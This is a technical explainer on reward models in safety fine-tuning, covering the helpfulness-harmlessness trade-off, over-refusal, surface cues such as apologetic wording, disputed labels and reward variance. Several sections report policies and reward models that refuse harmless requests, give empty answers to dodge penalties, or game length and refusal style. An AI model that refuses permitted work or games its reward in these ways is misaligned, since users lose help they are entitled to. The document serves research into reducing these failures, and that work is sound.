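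The team trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data did "significantly worse than chance" on the other, so the helpfulness-only models preferred the more harmful answer more often than not.

Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. They suggest that the models may first classify the request and then apply the standard that fits it, and that larger models would do this better.

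The policy also benefited. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the policy trained on both kinds of data as significantly more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness alone. But earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A bare refusal is probably enough for a high harmlessness score, and it is easy to learn. Their data collection made the problem worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer at each turn and the conversation continued from there, so the reward model's training data contained many answers to avoid and very few thoughtful replies to dangerous requests. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during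 reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. The team recommended asking people to choose the best answer in future work.

### Fifty-four reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the comparison with public models and newer tests. They took six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, and trained each separately on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, and both together. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 54 reward models. The table shows average accuracy on eight safety tests. Random scoring gets 25% on the RewardBench 2 test and 50% on the pairwise tests.

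| Test | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| RewardBench, offensive requests | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| Do Not Answer | 11.2 | 88.7 | 31.2 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| RM-Bench, should refuse | 8.3 | 97.4 | 84.0 |
| RM-Bench, should respond | 91.7 | 11.6 | 57.8 |
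| RewardBench 2, safety | 11.1 | 69.7 | 33.4 |

XSTest contains requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests with alarming words. The harmless-only models scored 98.7% on the first group and 5.8% on the second, close to the always-refuse scorer. That scorer looks safe on any test containing only dangerous requests. A policy trained on the harmless-only models' scores would learn to refuse questions about the history of bombs as well as requests for bomb designs.

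The helpful-only models had the opposite fault. On RewardBench's dangerous requests they scored the refusal above the harmful answer about once in 500 comparisons.

Averaging the two XSTest groups equally gives the mixed models 75%, against 52% for the harmless-only models and 51% for the helpful-only ones. Compared with the harmless-only models, the mixed models scored 13 points lower on requests that call for refusal and 58 points higher on harmless requests, a trade that most developers would accept. Tanwar and Atanasova correctly emphasise that the mixed models often did worse than the single-objective model suited to the task, but this comparison favours the single-objective models because it judges each one only on the task that suits it.

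The mixed models' results are harder to excuse on dangerous requests and on Do Not Answer, another set of requests that models should decline. On both sets, the mixed models scored the harmful answer above the refusal more than half the time, even though their training data included tens of thousands of harmlessness comparisons.

Tanwar and Atanasova use retention to measure how much is lost by mixing. Retention is the share of test cases the mixed model got right, out of those that at least one single-objective model got right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. It was high for simple judgements, such as ordinary instruction-following comparisons (0.96 on one set) and refusing offensive requests (0.87). It fell to about 0.24 on some sets from LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer is superficially attractive.

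Part of that loss may not reflect worse judgment. The harmless-only models scored 64% to 74% on the adversarial LLMBar sets, and Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to misleading answers. But the same models scored only 18% on the easiest ordinary comparisons, where one answer is plainly better. A model that gave attractive answers low scores in general would produce both results. When a mixed model stops making that mistake, it gets fewer adversarial comparisons right by accident, and its retention falls.

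Even when a mixed model ranked two answers correctly, its scores were closer to zero and its margins smaller than those of the single-objective models. This weakens the push towards the safe answer in PPO. Margins should shrink somewhat when labelers follow conflicting standards, but Bai and colleagues had found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, so margins can shrink more than the labels justify.

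### Inside the mixed models

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the networks. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given text. For each reward model, they picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the kind of data it was trained on. They then set those activations to zero and retested the model.

Removing these neurons from the harmless-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points on average. The drop ranged from about 24 points in the largest SmolLM2 model to almost nothing in GPT-2 Large. Removing the corresponding neurons from the helpful-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

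Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one objective while suppressing the other. Much of the data also fits a simpler explanation, that removing the neurons only weakens a strong bias. On XSTest, all four scores moved towards 50%. The harmless-only models fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on requests they should refuse and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on requests they should answer. The helpful-only models rose from 11.5% to 27.5% on the first type of request and fell from 91.4% to 70.1% on the second. Removing randomly chosen neurons did less harm, so the selected ones do matter, but this test alone doesn't show that they suppress anything.

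The next experiments give better evidence of a conflict. The important neurons in the helpful-only and harmless-only models overlapped by about 50% (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), compared with 30% for random sets drawn from the same layers. Tanwar and Atanasova then removed different groups of neurons from the mixed models.

| Neurons removed from the mixed models | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
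|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice the size of either exclusive group. Removing it did more than eight times as much damage on harmlessness tasks, so its size alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether shared neurons simply carry information that both objectives need, such as what the user is asking for. They copied activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model, a technique called activation patching. They scored a test +1 if both sets of copied activations changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones, so the two objectives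 seem to use the same neurons in incompatible ways when the task concerns safety. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, too close to zero to show much.

### Whether larger models have the same problem

The largest SmolLM2 model has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the reward models developers normally use, and all the training data came from HH-RLHF. Even among these small models, mixing lowers performance less as model size increases. The first three columns of results below show accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs of the kind each model was trained on. The last three show how the mixed model did on the safety tests.

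| SmolLM2 size | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed | Mixed: dangerous requests | Mixed: XSTest, should refuse | Mixed: XSTest, should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 15.3 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 35.7 | 89.6 | 67.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 69.0 | 98.1 | 68.1 |

The smallest mixed model, trained on both objectives, trails its single-objective counterparts by about 6 points on held-out pairs, and the largest trails by about 1. The largest also nearly matches its harmless-only counterpart on XSTest requests that call for refusal, and it answers far more of the harmless requests. But over-refusal hardly decreases with model size. The GPT-2 models show no steady trend, and the mixed version of GPT-2 Large did worse than the mixed version of GPT-2 Medium.

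Much larger models trained on broad preference data do better still. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports safety scores on the original RewardBench of 87.8% for a conventional Bradley-Terry model built on Llama-3 8B, 92.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 91.5% for a 340-billion-parameter model. Tanwar and Atanasova's largest SmolLM2 mixed model scores about 73% when the five RewardBench safety sets are weighted by size.

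These scores also give some evidence about over-refusal, which RewardBench 2 barely tests. Of the 740 safety pairs in the original benchmark, 250 have a harmless request that the model should answer. A scorer that always preferred the refusal would get at most 66%. A model that scores 92% overall makes about 59 errors, so even if all of them were on harmless requests, it would be right on at least three quarters of those requests.

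The severe interference in the 54 small models is therefore a poor guide to how often a leading reward model gets these comparisons wrong. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the larger models also had different training data, and going from 70 billion to 340 billion parameters brought no gain. The internal conflict might persist in large models without causing many errors, but Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments can't show whether it does.

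More capacity also won't correct the labels. If labelers put helpfulness first on dangerous prompts, as Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to do, a better reward model will only learn that preference more accurately.

### Scoring each quality separately

One way to reduce the conflict is to stop asking for a single overall judgement. ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang and colleagues built on Llama-3 8B, has 19 outputs, called heads, each trained to predict people's or models' numerical ratings of one quality, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. A small gating network reads the prompt and decides how much each head should count. The final score is

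$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big),$$

where $r_i$ is the output of head $i$ and the weights $g_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The subtracted term is there because most of the heads gave higher scores to longer answers. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ to remove that correlation on a reference dataset.

Suppose there are only two heads, helpfulness and safety, and no length correction. If the bomb design scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.1 and 1, the design scores higher overall when helpfulness has more than about 56% of the weight. For the history of bombs, a full answer scores 0.9 and 1 and a refusal 0.1 and 1, so the full answer scores higher whenever helpfulness has any weight. If the gating network gives safety most of the weight on both prompts, the right answer therefore scores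 higher on each. The gating network doesn't have to distinguish the dangerous request from the harmless one, but the safety head still has to score the history as harmless.

ArmoRM scored 92.2% on RewardBench's safety category, 4.4 points above the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its underlying network. It also gained 11.7 points on difficult chat comparisons, so the improvement wasn't specific to safety. The published comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the separate heads.

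Separate heads help only if they measure different things. An informal 2026 analysis, which was not peer reviewed, reported that ArmoRM's safety scores for 1,600 HH-RLHF answers correlated closely with its honesty and harmlessness scores (rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.84). If that is right, a developer who raises the weight on safety is also raising the weight on honesty and harmlessness.

The correlation doesn't show that the heads agree on truthful but dangerous answers, where they ought to differ, because the analysis pooled answers to many prompts and a poor answer is often poor in several ways at once. The results also depended heavily on the test. The safety head ranked about 52% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly but 87% of the dangerous-request pairs in RewardBench. The heads' names would need checking against the datasets that trained them, because a mislabelled head could produce the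 same pattern. Some developers train a separate cost model for harm instead of relying on heads within one network.

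## Surface cues and disputed labels

A separate reward model for harm doesn't have to trade safety against helpfulness, but the labelled pairs it learns from can still mislead it. The model may learn a feature that usually accompanies harm, such as violent vocabulary, instead of the harm itself. The labels may also conflict because annotators disagreed about which answer was more harmful.

Developers can test for surface cues by rewriting an answer without changing how harmful it is. If the score changes, the reward model is relying on a surface cue, which new training pairs that separate the cue from the harm can correct. Developers can find disputed labels by having several people label the same pair. If the labelers disagree, no reward model can match all of them, and the content rule needs to be clearer.

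### How a cue can stand in for harm

A crude scorer might add 2 points for an apologetic refusal and subtract 1 if the answer contains violent words. For the bomb request, the refusal would score 2 and the design −1, the same margin of 3 that gave a loss of only 0.05 in the earlier example. If every training pair looks like this one, training will barely change the scorer, and it will still fail when the cues don't match the harm.

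| Request | Better answer | Score | Worse answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a bomb | Apologetic refusal | 2 | Design with violent words | −1 |
| Design a bomb | Explains the danger of explosions, offers a safe topic | −1 | Apologises, then gives harmful detail with violent words | 1 |
| Design a bomb | The same explanation | −1 | Calm, polite design in neutral terms | 0 |
| Provide the history of bombs | Full history with violent words | −1 | Apologetic refusal | 2 |

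Only the first row is correct. A real reward model uses far more than two cues and won't fail this uniformly, but the Bradley-Terry loss can't distinguish a cue from the harm if both predict the labels equally well.

### Refusal phrases, length and tone

Even the safety part of RewardBench 2 contains a strong surface cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model write small programs that each check whether a text has a particular surface pattern. They kept the patterns that predicted the preferred answer in one portion of the data and again in another. The strongest pattern in the safety part was apologetic refusal wording, which multiplied the odds that an answer was preferred by up to 161.

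This describes only the benchmark, because Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model on it. Neither of the two text classifiers they tested relied on a pattern with an odds ratio of 10, so a strong association in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. This test also partly measures refusal wording, but a reward model could score points on it by recognising apologies without assessing harm.

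The training data for guard classifiers has a similar imbalance. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals among WildGuardMix's 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of the 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. Guards trained on these datasets are more likely to pass a harmful answer if it also contains refusal language.

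Two guards trained on data from another collection, Aegis2, were much less susceptible. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe answers, many of which explain the harm, offer other help or change the subject. The guards differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that more varied safe answers make a classifier less dependent on one kind of phrase. A reward model trained mostly on pairs of stock refusals and harmful answers would probably need more varied safe answers too.

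Length can mislead a reward model in either direction. A refusal is usually shorter than a harmful answer, but people comparing responses for helpfulness often choose the longer one. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues used a set of dialogue summaries in which 61% of the preferred summaries were the longer ones, although the criteria called for conciseness. After PPO with a conventional reward model, summaries were about 10% longer for a 2-billion-parameter policy and about 12% longer for a 7-billion-parameter one.

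*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect from tone. It used a language model to rewrite about 1% of the pairs in HH-RLHF without changing their meaning, then rescored them with a public reward model trained on that dataset. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the preferred answer became less positive, and by about 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. A harmful answer may therefore score slightly higher if it is calm and polite, but these results don't suggest that tone alone often reverses a ranking.

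Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only models scored a refusal above a proper answer for almost every harmless request that sounded dangerous. The alarming words may have caused this, but a model that scores refusals higher for every request would give the same result. Testing the models on pairs of answers where neither is a refusal and only one contains alarming words would distinguish the two explanations.

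### Matching the answer to the request

Whether a model should refuse depends on the request, but an early test suggested that the request barely affected some reward models' scores. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models with contrast instructions, which are pairs of similarly worded instructions with different right answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM.

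Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. The models were then given an instruction with two answers, one to that instruction and one to another instruction. They scored the matching answer higher in 53.6% of cases, where guessing would get 50%. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, got 82.8%.

A second test fixed the answer and measured how often it scored higher with its own instruction than with the other one. The models got 49.4% and the humans 81.7%. This result is weaker evidence against the models than the first test, because scores for different prompts share no common scale. The first test compares answers to the same prompt, which the models were trained to do. They may have failed it because both answers in an ordinary preference pair address the prompt, so a model can learn to rank them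 without checking relevance.

Shen and colleagues tried both training on answers with some words replaced by synonyms and averaging each score with the scores of similar training examples. Together, these remedies raised the results only to 57.3% and 54.1%.

None of this data concerned safety. The larger models' safety scores on the original RewardBench suggest that later reward models are better at matching answers to requests.

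### The drift into refusal

If a reward model overvalues refusals, the policy learns to refuse. Zhou and colleagues observed this when they trained two policies with PPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. To avoid it, they built a reward model that outputs text instead of a number. The model takes a prompt and one answer from a training pair, and learns to write the pair's preferred answer, even if that is the answer it was given.

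They then turn the reward model's text into a score for each token (a word or part of a word) in the policy's answer. Tokens get +1 until the answer first departs from the reward model's version. From that point on, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written a different token there, and 0 if it would have written the same one.

The table compares this method with conventional PPO. A separate reward model scored helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's for safety.

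| Training | Gemma 2B, helpfulness | Gemma 2B, safety win rate | Llama 2 7B, helpfulness | Llama 2 7B, safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −3.45 | 50% | −2.65 | 50% |
| Conventional reward model | −9.57 | 59% | −12.23 | 60% |
| Text-writing model, one total score | −9.16 | 71% | −8.22 | 64% |
| Text-writing model, token scores | −4.14 | 88% | −4.03 | 81% |

Conventional training made the models modestly safer but much less helpful. The spread of helpfulness scores also shrank, from 3.20 to 0.79 for the smaller model, which would be expected if the policy gave nearly the same refusal each time. It didn't refuse everything, though. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, fell only from 5.59 to 5.09, so it probably refused mainly sensitive prompts.

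Adding the token scores into one total recovered little of the smaller model's helpfulness, so most of that benefit came from scoring tokens separately. This makes sense because a single score rewards or penalises the whole answer, while token scores can penalise only the harmful part.

The positive scores were also necessary. When Zhou and colleagues used only the negative ones, the smaller policy produced an empty answer 68.5% of the time and the larger one 86%. An empty answer avoids every penalty, just as a bare refusal avoids every harmful statement. The experiment shows that the method preserves helpfulness on safety prompts, but neither measure in the table counts refusals of harmless requests.

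### Searching for wrongly scored answers

Developers can't list every misleading cue in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, therefore use the reward model's own scores to find its mistakes. Their method, REFORM, starts from a training pair with a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$. It looks for a variant $y'_+$ that is still good, or a variant $y'_-$ that is still bad, such that

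$$r(x,y'_+) < r(x,y_-) \quad\text{or}\quad r(x,y_+) < r(x,y'_-).$$

To find good answers with low scores, the search uses a policy trained to write preferred answers. At each step the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search chooses one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The result should still be a good answer because every token came from that policy. To find bad answers with high scores, the search uses a policy trained on reversed labels and chooses tokens that raise the score.

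Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether variants of good answers were still good and variants of bad answers still bad. They also tried making random edits and prompting a language model to change particular attributes. Both methods found overrated bad answers reasonably well but did poorly at finding underrated good ones, which REFORM was better at finding.

For the next stage, retraining, Pathmanathan and Huang choose the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The model ranks these pairs correctly with the most confidence, so they are also a plausible place to look for cues that happen to agree with the labels. The method generates variants of both answers in each pair and keeps those that the model misranks. It then pairs each underrated good variant with the original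 bad answer, and each overrated bad variant with the original good answer, and trains a new reward model on the old and new pairs together.

This raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790 in HH-RLHF and from 73,907 to 81,297 in BeaverTails, a safety preference dataset from Peking University. Both sets grew by 10%, which is two new pairs for every pair selected, so almost every variant must have passed the filter.

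To test the new models, Pathmanathan and Huang altered answers in four ways: adding padding, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less after REFORM than after ordinary training. REFORM also beat RRM, another data augmentation method, which expanded the training data eightfold. The exception was capitalisation, where REFORM did slightly worse.

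Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each test had 512 pairs, so the new reward models got about three and nine more pairs wrong, a small loss given the added robustness. Gemini rated policies trained with these models about as harmless as before or slightly more so.

REFORM depends on the variants being as good or bad as it assumes, but no person checked them before retraining. If the policy that should write good answers produces a harmful one, REFORM will teach the reward model to score it highly. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest adding human labels before retraining. They also note that the search finds failures but not their causes, and they don't claim it covers every rewording.

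Even before any alteration, the original model ranked more than a third of the HH-RLHF test pairs in the opposite order from their labels. Some of those labels may be wrong.

### When principles conflict

A labeler comparing two answers often has to decide which principle matters more. Suppose a user reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. One answer lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour, and tells the user to see a doctor. The other says the user is certainly healthy and should relax. A labeler who cares most about accuracy will choose the first, while one who cares most about reducing anxiety may choose the second.

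Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, adapted this example from a comic and measured how often such choices arise. They had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", if either did. They call a pair a consensus if at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other, a conflict if some principles favour each answer, and a case of indifference if no principle favours either.

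Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of response pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF. In these conflicts, HH-RLHF labelers most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least often favored helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle won every time. Reward models trained on these labels learned similar priorities. Across both datasets, they ordered between 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the labelers, compared with 28% and 36% for the most-downloaded public reward model for each dataset.

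The consensus pairs should have been easy to label, but labelers chose the answer that the principles opposed in 28.9% of them on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward models trained on the same data chose it less often, in about 22% and 13% of cases. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from thousands of labels, so one person's careless choices have little effect on it.

Buyl and colleagues call the labelers' departures from consensus arbitrary, which is too strong. The labelers never received these 21 principles and may have followed others. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's reading of each principle. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of HH-RLHF cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Some of the labelers' disagreement with the consensus is therefore probably disagreement with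 GPT-4o.

### When a disagreement is an error

Revel and colleagues studied the pairs that reward models rank against the human label. They compared two small public reward models from OpenAssistant, one trained before HH-RLHF was added to the data and one trained after. The earlier model agreed with the labels on 57% of the 160,800 pairs and the later model on 74%, so the later model still ranked 26% against the human label. In the abstract, this last figure describes the pairs where a model labeler disagreed with people, but in the results it is a share of the whole dataset.

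The model labeler, GPT-4 Turbo, marked each text as helpful or not and harmless or not. It gave both texts the same labels in 73% of the pairs, so the agreement rates below can cover only the other 27%.

| Reward model's ranking, before and after | Share of all pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |
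| Wrong both times | 18% | 34% |

When the reward model still disagreed with the label, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with it too. Many of these labels may be mistakes or close calls. Errors were more common when the rejected answer had good qualities or the preferred answer had bad ones. Revel and colleagues often couldn't tell the answers apart when they read pairs themselves. But two models can share a bias. If both favour a positive tone, they will both disagree with a labeler who correctly chose the blunter answer.

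Even an ideal reward model can't match every label when people disagree. If 70 out of 100 people prefer one answer, a model that ranks it first will match a randomly chosen person's label 70% of the time. If an average of 90% of people prefer the majority answer on half of a dataset and 60% do on the other half, the highest accuracy a model could expect on new labels is 75%. A score of 74% would then be close to the best possible. Without repeated labels for the same pairs, a developer can't tell how close a model is to this limit.

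Whether the reward model is wrong to disagree with a label depends on the content rules. If the rules clearly favour one answer, the reward model should score it higher even when the label favours the other, and the developer should correct the label. If the rules leave the choice open, either ranking is acceptable, but a large margin is a mistake because it rewards the policy much more for one answer.

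Developers can find many bad labels by having several people apply the content rules to pairs that the reward model ranks differently from the label. They also need to check some pairs where the ranking matches the label. A labeler who skims an answer and sees an apology may miss the harmful detail that follows, and a reward model that has learned to favour apologies will make the same mistake.

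## Why a reward model has to fit the model it trains

Better labels and fewer misleading cues make a reward model more accurate, but a more accurate reward model may still train a worse policy. During training, a reward model affects the policy only through the scores it gives that policy's completions, and those completions can be quite different from the answers in a benchmark.

A reward model can fit a policy in three ways. It can come from the same chain of checkpoints, as when a developer builds the reward model from the instruction-tuned model that PPO will then train. It can be trained on the kinds of request that the policy will face in training. And it can be trained on the policy's own completions instead of other models' text. A reward model can fit in any one of these ways without the others. For example, one built from the policy's own checkpoint may have been trained only on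 answers that GPT-4 wrote.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the instruction-tuned Tulu 3 8B and using prompts from the Tulu preference data. They report the average score on nine tasks for the best checkpoint in each run. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu pairs scored 60.3. The best-of-16 column below covers a different set of tasks, so its scores are comparable only with each other.

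| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, data includes Tulu pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu lineage, deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tulu lineage, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

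Accuracy made almost no difference to the policy's score among the nine reward models in the first row. The one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores of all but improved the policy by at most 2.3 points.

The cleanest test of lineage holds the data and training settings fixed. After one pass through the Tulu pairs at the same learning rate, two Tulu-based reward models produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. A Llama-based reward model produced a policy that scored 56.4, even though the reward model itself did more than 9 points better on the benchmark.

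The evidence that matching prompts help is weaker. With lineage and settings fixed, a reward model trained on both datasets led to a score of 60.4, and one trained on the Skywork pairs alone led to 58.5. This 1.9-point gap isn't much larger than the 1.3-point gap between two Llama-based models with identical listed settings. The Tulu pairs also include both matching prompts and completions from the starting policy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompts.

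The difference in lineage was also small. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), since mixing tokenizers complicates PPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B come from the same pre-trained model and differ only in their later training. The reward model doesn't have to come from the exact checkpoint the policy starts from, though. Two reward models built from the final Tulu model, which had already gone through DPO and reinforcement learning, did about as well as the rest.

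It isn't clear why lineage matters, but it may be because reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank completions from eight language models on 977 prompts, and each family of reward models ranked its own base model's completions higher than the other families did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style instead of towards better answers.

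The scale of the scores is another possible cause. With a fixed penalty $\beta$, closely spaced scores move the policy less. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap, but this change would only make up for scores about a third smaller.

The Llama-based models were the best of the 17 at best-of-N selection, so poor fit seems to hurt training much more than selection. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model lineage instead of downloading the finished reward model.

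### Whether the result covers safety

The nine tasks come from an evaluation suite with twelve entries, one of which is an average of six safety tests. Malik and colleagues say they left out two entries, a coding test and a reading test. That would leave ten, so a third entry must also be missing.

The PPO results in *RewardBench 2* almost certainly contain no measure of safety. In the scores published in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the nine tasks other than safety average 54.0 for the starting policy and 60.3 for the DPO model, almost exactly the figures in *RewardBench 2*. With safety included, the averages would be 57.9 and 63.0.

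Safety can also fall while the other scores rise. The DPO model's nine-task average was about 6 points higher than the starting policy's, but its safety average was lower, at 87.2 compared with 93.1. In the 70-billion-parameter version, safety fell from 94.4 to 89.0. A PPO run that matches the DPO model on the nine tasks could therefore have made the policy less safe.

Applying the lineage result to safety fine-tuning is therefore an inference. It is plausible because the nine tasks range from arithmetic to open-ended chat. But telling a refusal from a bomb design takes less skill than most of those tasks, so a reward model from another lineage may do it well enough.

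### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why fit matters. Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the completions that a policy actually produces for a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

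The right-hand side is half the average squared margin between two completions drawn at random from the policy. A completion that the policy almost never generates barely affects this average, however extreme its score.

PPO learns from the differences between scores, so its updates are tiny if all the scores are nearly equal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t_\gamma$ needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount $\gamma$ satisfies

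$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, the average runs over the training prompts, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The bound covers both the reward model's score and the true quality that the score is meant to track. A small initial gradient (the direction and size of the update) wouldn't prove this alone, because the gradient could grow quickly once training began. The proof shows that low variance also prevents that rapid growth.

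The bound doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. A reward model can rank every completion correctly and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to generate. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can improve true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong but scores one good completion much higher than the rest.

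They also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives blatant bomb designs very low scores but can't tell safe partial help from a careful answer with one dangerous detail. It would work well for training a policy that writes blatant designs half the time. If a policy has stopped writing them but still lets dangerous details through, the reward model would give nearly equal scores to all of that policy's answers, and one that detects such details would be more useful.

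The theory assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Its two comparisons between reward models also assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible completion. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so Razin and colleagues also tested their conclusions on language models.

### When the policy already refuses

Suppose a reward model gives every harmful completion one score and every safe completion another, with a margin of $m$ between them. If the policy complies harmfully in a share $p$ of its samples, the reward variance is

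$$p(1-p)\,m^2.$$

| Share of harmful completions | Margin of 2 | Margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.0036 |
| 1% | 0.0396 | 0.0004 |

The same perfect ranking can give a variance of 1 or of 0.0004. If these were averages over all training prompts, the bound's minimum time would be about 3 times as long at a variance of 0.0396 as at 1, and about 14 times as long at 0.0004. The actual slowdown could be larger, since the bound gives only a minimum.

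A policy entering late safety fine-tuning often looks like the bottom row, because instruction tuning has already taught it to refuse most dangerous requests. The low variance is therefore partly a sign of success. If 1% of completions are still harmful, removing them raises the average score by only 0.02, even with a margin of 2. But at that rate, a policy that receives a million dangerous requests would still give about 10,000 harmful answers, and the low variance leaves training with little signal for removing them.

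In GRPO, about 85% of groups of 16 completions from this policy contain no harmful ones. In those groups, the algorithm compares refusals only with each other, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even trivial differences in reward. The policy may learn which style of refusal earns more reward without learning anything about harm.

High variance isn't always useful either. If tone and length make scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 among completions that are equally safe or equally harmful, they add 0.09 to the variance. Even with a margin of 2, they would then account for about 70% of the total variance for the policy that complies 1% of the time, compared with about 8% for the policy that complies half the time.

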